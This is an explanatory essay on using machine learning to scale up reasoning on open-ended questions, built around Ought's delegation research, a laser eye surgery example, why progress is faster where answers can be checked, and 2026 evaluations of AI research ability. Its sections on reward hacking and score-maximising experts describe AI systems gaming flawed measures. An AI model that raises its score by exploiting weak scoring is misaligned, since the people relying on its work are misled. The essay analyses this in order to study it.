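# Using machine learning to scale up human reasoning on open-ended questions

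## What is an open-ended question, and what would it mean to scale up thinking about one?

A question is open-ended when working out what counts as a good answer is part of the task. Examples include whether to have an operation and what risks a new technology carries. Scaling up reasoning means trying to use machine learning, in which computer programs improve at a task by learning from examples or feedback, to do more and better thinking about such questions. The research group Ought set out the programme between 2018 and 2022. Its main example was a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery instead.

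LASIK, the usual operation, reshapes the cornea with a laser so that the eye can focus without a lens. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a June 2019 talk by the group's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes a person who wants a good answer about whether to have the surgery but does not feel able to decide alone. The answer has to combine facts about risks and costs with the person's own preferences, including how much weight they give to each kind of reason. Doctors know some of the facts, and former patients know others. Suppose one expert answers that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, while another answers that over ten years the surgery will save more money and time than it takes. Both answers look sensible. The person could try to choose between them by seeing how such operations turn out or by going through the experts' reasoning,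 but Ought argued that neither is easy.

Outcomes can take years to appear, as they do in laser eye surgery. In *Twelve-Year Follow-Up of Laser In Situ Keratomileusis for Moderate to High Myopia*, Ikeda, Shimizu and colleagues (2017) reviewed the records of 37 patients (68 eyes). Between three months and twelve years after surgery, the eyes drifted back towards short-sightedness by an average of 0.74 dioptres (the unit opticians use to measure lenses). After twelve years, three quarters of the eyes were within one dioptre of the intended correction. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who stopped coming to check-ups, but even a larger study could only give twelve-year results for surgery as it was done twelve years earlier.

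Outcomes are also hard to interpret. Seminara, in *Postoperative Symptoms and Satisfaction With LASIK Surgery*, summarised two American studies that surveyed 534 patients before and after the operation. Only 1 to 4% were dissatisfied with their vision afterwards, and symptoms as a whole became less common. Yet the rate of new symptoms within three months was 43% in the study of Navy personnel and 46% in the study of civilians. Patients also reported more symptoms on a private questionnaire than they told their doctors, so that the usual records may understate the true rates by a factor of two to four. Surgeons' groups announced the same data under opposite headlines: compare ESCRS's *FDA releases LASIK patient survey, warns of large numbers of dissatisfied patients* with a press release from the Refractive Surgery Alliance, *Long-Awaited FDA Report on LASIK Confirms Safety and Effectiveness*.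 (The ESCRS is the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons, and the FDA is the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.)

Asking patients about their quality of life, as well as testing their eyesight, helps somewhat. Peyman, Irajpour and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of Life After Laser Vision Correction*, pooled eleven studies and found that quality of life improved after surgery, though no study followed patients for more than twelve months. They note that eye-chart results do not necessarily match patients' own impressions. They also note that patients may call the operation a success to justify having chosen it, though they expect this effect to be negligible in questionnaires. Most of this evidence favours the operation, but it does not settle whether a particular person who often drives at night should accept some chance of seeing halos around lights in order to stop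 wearing glasses.

That leaves the experts' reasoning. The person asks a surgeon because the surgeon knows more, but this also means the person cannot check whether everything the surgeon knows supports the advice. Economists have studied this situation for decades under the name "credence goods". In markets for these goods, the seller can typically see what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot verify the quality of the service even after receiving and paying for it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

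### Closed tasks and open-ended questions

Ought distinguished open-ended tasks from closed ones, where anyone can easily check whether the task has been done, and gave three pairs of examples. Winning a game of Go is closed because the players can count the territory on the board, whereas designing a great board game is open-ended. A great game should be fun, but the designer has to work out what fun is. Stuhlmüller added in the talk that it should perhaps also bring people together, which is no easier to define. Raising a company's revenue is closed because anyone can check whether the figure went up. Raising the value the company creates for society is open-ended because that value means different things for different companies and at different times, it depends partly on the views of whoever is asking, and some of the consequences lie far in the future. Persuading Bob to buy a book is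 closed, since it's easy to check whether he bought it. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended because someone must first find out what he needs help with and which kinds of help he would prefer.

In the last two pairs, the closed task is a tempting substitute for the open-ended one. A company's revenue is easy to look up in its accounts, and a company that creates value for society may well earn more. A bookseller who knows what Bob needs may well make the sale. But a company can also earn more without creating value for society, and a bookseller can sell Bob a book he doesn't need. A seller who gets credit only for the sale has no reason to care whether the book meets Bob's needs.

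Questions can be more or less open-ended. "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts about LASIK discuss?" is nearly closed, because anyone can check the answer by reading ten posts. An answer to "What factors should I consider?" is harder to check, and an answer to "Should I have the surgery?" is harder still. Large open-ended questions also contain closed parts, such as how well a patient reads an eye chart three months after surgery, which can be measured directly.

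A question can also have a definite right answer that the person asking cannot check. Someone who has not read an article cannot tell which of two summaries is accurate, but anyone who has read it can. Ought's first experiments used reading questions like this "for the sake of simplicity", and the group planned to use questions that depend on people's preferences later. This made the experiments possible to score, but they tested only one part of the difficulty, the gap in knowledge between the person asking and the experts. They left out the other part, which is uncertainty about what a good answer would be.

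### Delegating to experts who want a good score

Ought treated this as a problem of delegation. Its approach was to find experts, human or machine, who could in principle answer the question, and then give them a strong incentive to answer it well. As a worst case short of malice, Ought assumed that the experts do not care about the person asking and want only to maximise the score their answers receive. The task is then to score answers in a way that makes these experts as helpful as experts who do care, even when the person scoring cannot tell good work from bad.

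A human expert's score might be a payment, while a machine's is a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a program to increase. In this kind of training, the program tries different actions and adjusts itself to favour those that score well. The machine expert of most interest here is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore write answers to questions. The judge is the person or model that decides which answer is better, despite knowing less than whoever produced it. Ought asked its audience to picture a judge choosing between two answers from a language model, with the choice serving as the model's reward.

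When researchers have the ground truth, the known right answer to a question, they can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with it. Otherwise they have to base the reward on a stand-in, which will have gaps. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. This could easily happen with the surgery question. Suppose a clinic paid its advisers according to how well their clients saw three months later. ESCRS reported that more than 95% of patients in the American survey had 20/20 vision at that point with both eyes open and without glasses, so an adviser could earn well by recommending surgery to nearly everyone. The adviser's pay would not depend on whether clients saw halos, or on how far their eyes had drifted by the twelfth year. If the clinic instead based pay on scores that clients gave the advice as soon as they had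 read it, the most persuasive writers would earn the most.

People already face versions of this problem. In Ought's example, a donor who funds cancer research wants to rule out dead ends quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want to look impressive, publish papers and advance their careers. For machines, Ought pointed to Facebook's news feed, which optimises the time people spend on the page because the value they get from it isn't measurable.

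Stuhlmüller acknowledged that assuming experts care only about their score is too simple for people, who also differ in what they know and need tools that suit them, and that it may be too simple for machines. He expected that researchers would eventually have to assume more about what goes on inside an expert. He preferred to start with few assumptions because a scheme that works for experts with no goodwill should work for many kinds of expert. Starting this way also allowed Ought to run its experiments with people. The language models of 2019 could not answer complex questions, so human participants stood in for the machines.

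### What scaling up could mean

At its simplest, scaling up reasoning means doing more of it. A person considering surgery might read for a few evenings, whereas a machine could read every trial and every patient's account. Ought imagined machines becoming as good at open-ended questions as they had recently become at generating realistic faces. It thought such machines could apply "magnitudes more cognitive work" to a question such as which causes to support than people have in all of history.

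Scaling up thinking can also mean checking answers better. In March 2019 Ought changed its experiments from producing answers to judging them. Ought reasoned that if experts can already produce good answers, the person asking needs a way to tell which answers are good, and that this is often easier than producing them. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes less work than solving it. On this view, most of the thinking can stay inside the expert, and machine learning should help whoever judges the answers.

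Ought's earliest stated aim was to "leverage machine learning to help people think", as quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, which explains the foundation's first grant to the group. By 2022 Ought was building a research assistant called Elicit, and hoped it would extend what experts could do and make good reasoning available to people who lack the time, training or energy to do it alone. Success in this sense means that the person thinks better. Someone who learned that night vision mattered more to them than the cost of glasses would have gained something, even if no machine ever recommended for or against the surgery.

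Progress in one of these senses need not bring progress in the others. A language model could write a thousand pages about LASIK and leave the reader no better able to tell whether the pages were right. Someone could use a reliable checking procedure to reach the correct decision without understanding why it was correct. A tool can also make people feel wiser without improving their decisions. Elicit, by then a company, warned that it is easier to train AI systems to produce outputs that look good than outputs that are well reasoned.

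Elicit defines good reasoning as reasoning that reliably leads to true beliefs and good decisions. This definition is sensible but hard to apply to open-ended questions, because showing that a method is reliable means counting how often it succeeds, and success on such questions is not easy to define. Researchers can instead test a method on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, then assume that a method that works on those will also work on open-ended questions. One of the main disputes about the programme is still how safe that assumption is.

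### Who proposed it, and why

Stuhlmüller founded Ought as a non-profit after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and research at Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave it $525,000 in May 2018, and listed among its reasons the enthusiasm of Paul Christiano, who advised the foundation on technical matters. Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, sat on Ought's board and made a separate grant to it. He worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people actually want, and called Ought "one of the most promising projects" in that field.

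Ought ended its experiments on judging answers in late 2019 and turned to building tools, first for forecasters and then for researchers who needed to review scientific papers. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit, the tool for researchers, when Ought described it in April 2022. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, with $9 million in funding and most of Ought's staff, and Ought itself almost entirely stopped operating (Ought, 2023). Elicit now says on its website, *AI for research & decision-making*, that more than 5 million researchers use it.

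Ought argued that the most important questions people face, from climate policy to choosing a career, are open-ended and that people answer them badly, so better ways of answering such questions would help with all of them at once. The group also saw delegation as central to alignment, because a powerful system that optimises a poor substitute for what people want could do much more harm than a news feed that does the same.

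A reader of the 2022 announcement questioned whether better reasoning would be good for the world, since Elicit might also make careless or selfish companies, armies and governments more competent. Ought replied that it especially wanted careless people to use the tool, because they would then notice more of the unintended consequences of their plans, and that it favoured altruistic users when deciding whom to work with. The reader remained uneasy because powerful institutions seldom do enough even about dangers they can foresee, such as pandemics. Ought's reply depends on the assumption that better planning makes people more careful, and Ought offered it as a current guess that it would revise if the harms turned out to outweigh the benefits.

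The other part of the argument was about timing. In 2019 Ought wrote that people knew how to use AI only for tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. If that continued, AI would keep getting better at measurable tasks and making the world more complicated, but decisions about how to use it would be no better than before.

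## Why has machine learning improved faster where answers can be checked?

Machine learning's progress in generating realistic faces took about five years, and Ought hoped to see similar progress on open-ended questions. Faces are a good comparison because realism does not sound like something a machine could check. People recognise a real face at once but find it hard to say what makes it look real, yet programs learned to produce realistic faces without anyone first defining "realistic".

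### How programs learned to make realistic faces

Much of that progress goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a method for training two neural networks together. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little. One network, the generator, turns random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The other, the discriminator, takes a picture, x, and estimates the probability, D(x), that it is a real photograph and not the generator's work. *Generative Adversarial Nets* compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each of which has to improve because the other does.

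Each round of training has two steps. In the first, the computer takes a batch of real photographs and a batch of generated pictures, and adjusts the discriminator so that D(x) rises for the photographs and falls for the fakes. The computer knows which batch each picture came from, so it can score every estimate without human help. In the second step it generates new pictures and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives them a higher probability of being real. Since the discriminator is itself a mathematical function, calculus shows which way to change each of the generator's numbers. Both steps work on the same formula:

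$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

E stands for an average, taken over real photographs in the first term and generated pictures in the second. V is highest when the discriminator gives every photograph a probability near 1 and every fake one near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a generated face a 10% chance of being real, that face contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives the face a 50% chance, the contribution falls to about −0.69.

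For any given generator, the best possible discriminator compares how often a picture occurs among the photographs with how often it occurs among the fakes. If it is three times as common among the photographs, the right estimate is 3/4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when its pictures occur exactly as often as they do in the photographs. The right estimate is then 1/2 for every picture, and the discriminator can only guess. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee that real ones will reach this point. Early in training, the fakes are so crude that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and small improvements hardly change V. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at this stage.

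The new method's first results were modest. On a standard collection of faces, it scored 2,057 on an estimate of how well its pictures matched real ones, against 2,110 for an older method, with overlapping margins of error. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate worked poorly for complex data such as pictures, though they knew of nothing better. So researchers in 2014 had no good measure of realism, but training required only a store of photographs and a record of which pictures came from it. In this sense, making realistic faces was a closed task, even though "realistic" sounds subjective.

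Image generators make pictures from written descriptions. Many use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise that the computer has added to a real picture, so the original picture serves as the right answer. News sites use generated pictures to illustrate articles. For example, The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* appeared under a picture from Google's Nano Banana Pro. An editor still has to decide whether a picture suits its article.

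### Games, code and mathematics

Easy checking explains much of the progress in other closed tasks too. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. A programmer can write tests that show within seconds whether code works. In mathematics, a computer can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or check a whole proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every logical step explicit.

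Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined the methods used for games and proofs. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), a Korean newspaper report, researchers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and used reinforcement learning to train the system to prove them, as an earlier program had been trained to play Go. When AlphaProof faced a hard problem, it generated millions of similar ones and practised on those first. It solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 human contestants had solved. In the same report, the mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee says that AlphaEvolve, a related system that writes its solutions as code, can be wrong eight times out of ten and still be useful for the other two, because the code is easy to check.

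A program could not learn about laser eye surgery in this way, because the results come too slowly and what counts as a good result varies from patient to patient. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) treats these as separate difficulties. People may agree on what success means for a new drug but have to wait years to see it. A new concept, as entropy once was, may have no agreed standard of success, because its value depends on later work that it makes possible. This second difficulty arises even in mathematics. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify.

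Progress has been very fast where answers can be checked quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. FrontierMath is a much harder set of problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a FrontierMath score of 2% at the start of its forecasting survey, or 24% once OpenAI's o3 model had appeared, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a revised version, and that its predecessor scored 83.0%. The two sets of FrontierMath figures do not cover the same problems, so they cannot be compared directly, but the latest score is close to the maximum.

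The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model may have succeeded on older flaws partly because it had seen them in training. It scored 39% on a version OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. A computer can check attacks on the newer flaws as easily as attacks on the older ones, so being easy to check does not by itself make a task easy. Scores on much professional work were also well below the maximum.

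By autumn OpenAI was applying its models to unsolved problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts. It later withdrew three, all from the group without Lean proofs. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, so a laboratory can try thousands of problems and keep the solutions that pass the checks.

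In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and at 17 million lines of Lean it was far too long for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the Mathlib statement, and several proof checkers confirmed the logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several checkers are better than one because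 they are written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

The experts had to judge meaning only when vetting the statement, and they had done that before the proof existed. No one could write a similar statement of what it means to decide well about eye surgery. The check also established that the proof was correct before mathematicians understood it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* expected them to spend months working out how the proof works, and raised the possibility that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In a post that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, expected this ability to extend further, but only as far as "anything you can definitely test".

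### When a measure replaces the aim

Without a proof checker or a store of correct examples, developers have to train on a substitute measure. Ought's example is the time people spend on Facebook's news feed. Suppose one post answers a reader's question in a minute, while another starts a quarrel that keeps the reader on the site for ten. A program that ranks posts by time spent will learn to show the quarrel.

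Such a measure can work well at first. People leave a feed full of dull posts, so removing those posts serves readers and raises the score. Once the dull posts are gone, the program can gain more minutes only from posts that hold attention for other reasons, and better optimisation may then make the feed worse. Asking readers which posts were worth their time would probably give a better measure, though it has the same weakness as paying a clinic's advisers by their clients' ratings. Ought gave no figures for the harm, so its example is best read as an argument about incentives.

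Even face generation has a version of this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator is trained too long without updating the discriminator, it may turn many different random inputs into the same picture. That picture may look real, but the generator has failed to capture the variety of human faces. Researchers can spot this failure by looking at a page of results. They have no such page for a news feed that wastes people's evenings, and the feed still scores well on its own measure.

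### Testing the explanation

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that older software automated whatever a programmer could specify, while newer software automates whatever someone can verify, because reinforcement learning needs automatic feedback. According to The Decoder, he thinks this is why coding and mathematics have gained more than writing or consulting. But the difference could partly be an illusion, because progress is easier to see where there is a score. A model might have become much better at consulting without any improvement in its benchmark results.

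Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They looked at self-improvement loops, in which an AI system uses its own failures to change its training data, its instructions and tools, or the model itself, and keeps the changes that help. They collected 45 such systems and counted the fields in which each had a working loop. They also graded 22 fields by how people verify results, on a scale from 1 (an automatic test) to 5 (an expert's opinion, with no ground truth). The table gives their counts and the average score of leading models in the fields that had a score.

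| Grade | How people verify results | Examples | Fields | Loops | Average model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic tests, exact answers | Software, olympiad mathematics | 9 | 41 | 91.6% |
| 2 | Simulation | Game worlds, engineering design | 2 | 10 | 55.0% |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Single-cell genomics | 2 | 2 | 58.6% |
| 4 | Experiments with instruments | Materials science, robotics | 3 | 1 | 32.6% |
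| 5 | Expert judgement | Law, history, economics | 6 | 1 | 72.2% |

There were fewer loops where results were harder to verify, with a rank correlation of −0.75 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The one loop in law is hardly an exception, since it classified criminal charges, a narrow task with an answer key. Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, rather than capability, sets the frontier.

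The second half of that claim goes beyond the data. Capability also correlated with more loops, at +0.64. After allowing for how people verify results, the correlation fell to +0.45, with a p-value of 0.08, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 17 fields, the survey could not establish whether capability has a separate effect. The correlation between verification and loops was stronger, at −0.67 after allowing for capability.

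The measures have weaknesses. Tan and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, though they published a reason for each one. They also added four fields because new systems had built loops there, and all four had grades of 1 or 2. Adding them could have created part of the pattern, but the correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.79, in the earlier survey of 18 fields. The capability scores are a bigger problem. Several scores for grade 5 fields come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering multiple-choice questions, while the software score comes from a 2026 model. Newer models would probably do better in history and economics, which would make the lack of loops there more striking. However, exam scores overstate a model's practical ability. The best score on questions from the American medical licensing exam was 97.4%, while the best on simulated consultations, from a different and older model,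 was 62.1%. If the survey had measured capability by practical work in every field, capability might have explained more of the pattern.

The survey also counted only where researchers had built loops, so it does not measure how much faster models improved as a result. Researchers may favour software because they are programmers and the tests are easy to run, which fits the idea that effort goes where checking is easy. But the survey found no loops in engineering design, which engineers can check by simulation.

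### What learning from text changed

A simple version of the explanation doesn't easily account for the last row of the table. Models scored 72% on average in fields where experts have to judge the results, well above their average in fields with simulations or instruments. These scores come from exam questions, but the models still had to learn the material somewhere, and almost no one had built self-improvement loops to teach it.

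Language models are trained mostly by predicting text. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was only 1%. No one has to mark the answers, because the rest of the document supplies them, just as a collection of photographs supplies the training signal for recognizing faces.

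Predicting text is a closed task, but doing it well takes knowledge that is also useful for open-ended tasks. To predict medical articles and patients' forum posts about LASIK, a model has to learn something about the complications and about how people weigh them against the nuisance of glasses. Tan and colleagues note that large models became able to do new tasks from a few examples, without special training for each. Later training on people's preferences made the models better at following instructions.

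A model can thus get better at open-ended questions without any check on its answers to them, as long as something closely related is easy to check. This is an exception to Ought's view in 2019 that machine learning worked only with clear metrics or quick feedback on the task itself. But the penalty measures how well the model predicted what someone wrote, and the writer may have been wrong. A confident forum post containing a false claim about LASIK is as good a target for prediction as a careful one. Text prediction can teach a model to write plausible answers of many kinds, but it provides no signal about which of two plausible answers is better. Automatic checks can provide that signal in mathematics and code, which may be why models have improved so much more there than in fields where they had only text to learn from.

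A language model can now do the work Ought needed people for in 2019. It can write equally fluent cases for and against laser eye surgery in seconds, but the person who asked still has to decide which to believe.

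## How good are current models at open-ended work, and how can anyone tell?

Open-ended work has no answer key, so evaluators have to choose another way to judge how well a model does it. In 2026 they tried reviews by authors who had studied the same question, comparisons with published papers, the preferences of groups of experts, and the standards of an employer. The best models did better than people on some of these tests and clearly worse on others. Most of the tests use research as their example, since a researcher has to choose a question, find a way to study it and decide what the results mean.

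### Review by people who have studied the same question

Academic conferences judge research without an answer key by sending papers to reviewers who do not know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by a system called The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and a major language-research conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that conference reviews are too erratic to measure research ability. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many cheap AI-written papers and report only the ones that are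 accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues, including researchers at Princeton University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposed an alternative called shadow evaluation. They give the main research question of an unpublished paper to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a long task on its own by running code, browsing the web and using other tools. The agent writes its own paper, and the researchers who wrote the original paper review it as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have seen the findings, because they aren't public, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

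The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have shifted away from the kind a model can handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. It could also ask several AI reviewers to comment on drafts.

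The original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, giving the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents handled the engineering well, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their opening ideas were also good, and the reviewers noticed a resemblance to their own early approaches.

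The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas. They used small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked, and they dropped an idea as soon as it failed one of these weak tests. In the project on tables, the agent abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than four days left, but used them to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

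Feedback did not help much. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the flaws the human reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not start again. This fits Ought's view that recognising good work is often easier than producing it. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

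The main weakness of the method is that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because some of the defects were plain to see. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, for example, and one had no figures in its main text. But there were only two papers, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the test compares the agents only with a conference's standard.

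The evaluators could have been biased too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges that two members of the core team are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself explosively. To limit the effect, the team recruited collaborators with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions in advance. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about engineering, where nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

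The team also repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent found a realistic data set, whereas the Claude agent had mostly worked without one. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. Both companies have since released stronger models. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

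### Comparison with an expert's published work

A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper. Comparing short research proposals is much quicker, and it can be done without revealing who wrote them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) introduced SnyderBench, which compares models' proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's doctoral advisor.

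They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Each model first saw summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, and tried the task 15 times. Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics, chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well. All graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about something important, assuming that nobody knew the answer yet.

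Models have become much better at designing studies. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's published ones only 9% of the time, but almost all the new models since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's. Early models typically proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak because such states differ in many other ways. The models of 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law has divided similar people or places into groups that a researcher can compare.

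The models mostly lost on the importance of the question. Hall and Myers are unsure how to interpret this, because the human graders did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were better. They suggest that people may value a research question partly because another person chose it. That explanation is hard to apply when graders don't know who wrote the proposals, unless they could guess. If the graders had chosen at random, though, the models would have won about half of the comparisons. Their steady losses suggest that the graders shared some standard, perhaps one that comes mainly from the AI graders.

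The result on design also needs some caution. Snyder's designs had already worked with real data, whereas a model's natural experiment may look convincing and then fail because the records don't exist or the groups aren't comparable. Many of the Snyder papers are also decades old, and the models could draw on what researchers have written about study design since. SnyderBench therefore shows that models can now propose designs that specialists find persuasive, but it doesn't show that they can carry out better studies than Snyder.

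### Agreement with experts

Another approach is to test whether a model can recognise good proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research. Much of that research concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet, and no early result can settle which project was the right one. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores a point when it prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred.

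The hard part was finding preferences that experts shared. For each research question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of proposals, which four researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the scores of the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points brought it to 77%.

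Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models at long practical tasks. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, agreeing with the experts on 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

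The 77% figure for humans is less reliable than it looks. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores drawn at random, one for each proposal, from the available researchers. On the 50 pairs where the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A reader of *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

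Tests of agreement with experts can show that a model is behind the experts but not that it has passed them, because a model with better judgement would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues also had to remove the cases on which experts disagreed, which may be the most open-ended ones.

### Answers that no critic can fault

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) proposes a test that could still work when models know more than the people grading them. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models try to find a mistake in either. If they fail, another model answers the question, and the first model looks for a mistake in that answer. It has to point to something specific, such as a step in a proof that does not follow. A panel of models votes on whether the criticism is valid. If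 the panel is split, people decide, and they need to check only the disputed step. The answer counts as correct if no criticism succeeds.

The scoring works like a chess rating. If a model has strength β and a question has difficulty θ, the chance that the model's answer survives is

$$P(\text{survives}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \theta)}}$$

The chance is 50% when strength and difficulty are equal, and about 73% when strength is higher by 1. A computer can estimate both numbers from thousands of wins and losses, so nobody has to say in advance which questions are hard. Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models. The rankings agreed well with those from ordinary tests, and they changed little when weaker models replaced the human judges.

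A successful criticism shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may only have faced poor critics. The method also depends on errors that someone can verify from a small part of the answer. Marro and colleagues say it suits subjective questions less well. For example, a critic of advice on laser eye surgery could show that the adviser had misquoted a complication rate. It would be much harder to point to a sentence that proves the adviser gave too little weight to night vision.

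### An open method with a measurable end

The most favourable results for models come from tasks where the approach is open-ended but success is easy to measure. TasteVal, which is unrelated to TASTE, consists of eight such tasks in AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. Its creators keep the details secret so that models cannot learn the tasks in advance. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models against 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

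Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate research judgement from programming skill. The model under test designs an experiment and describes it in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model under test then chooses what to try next. The human experts gave their instructions to the same coding model, which was not told whether they came from a person. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

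They measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same result:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

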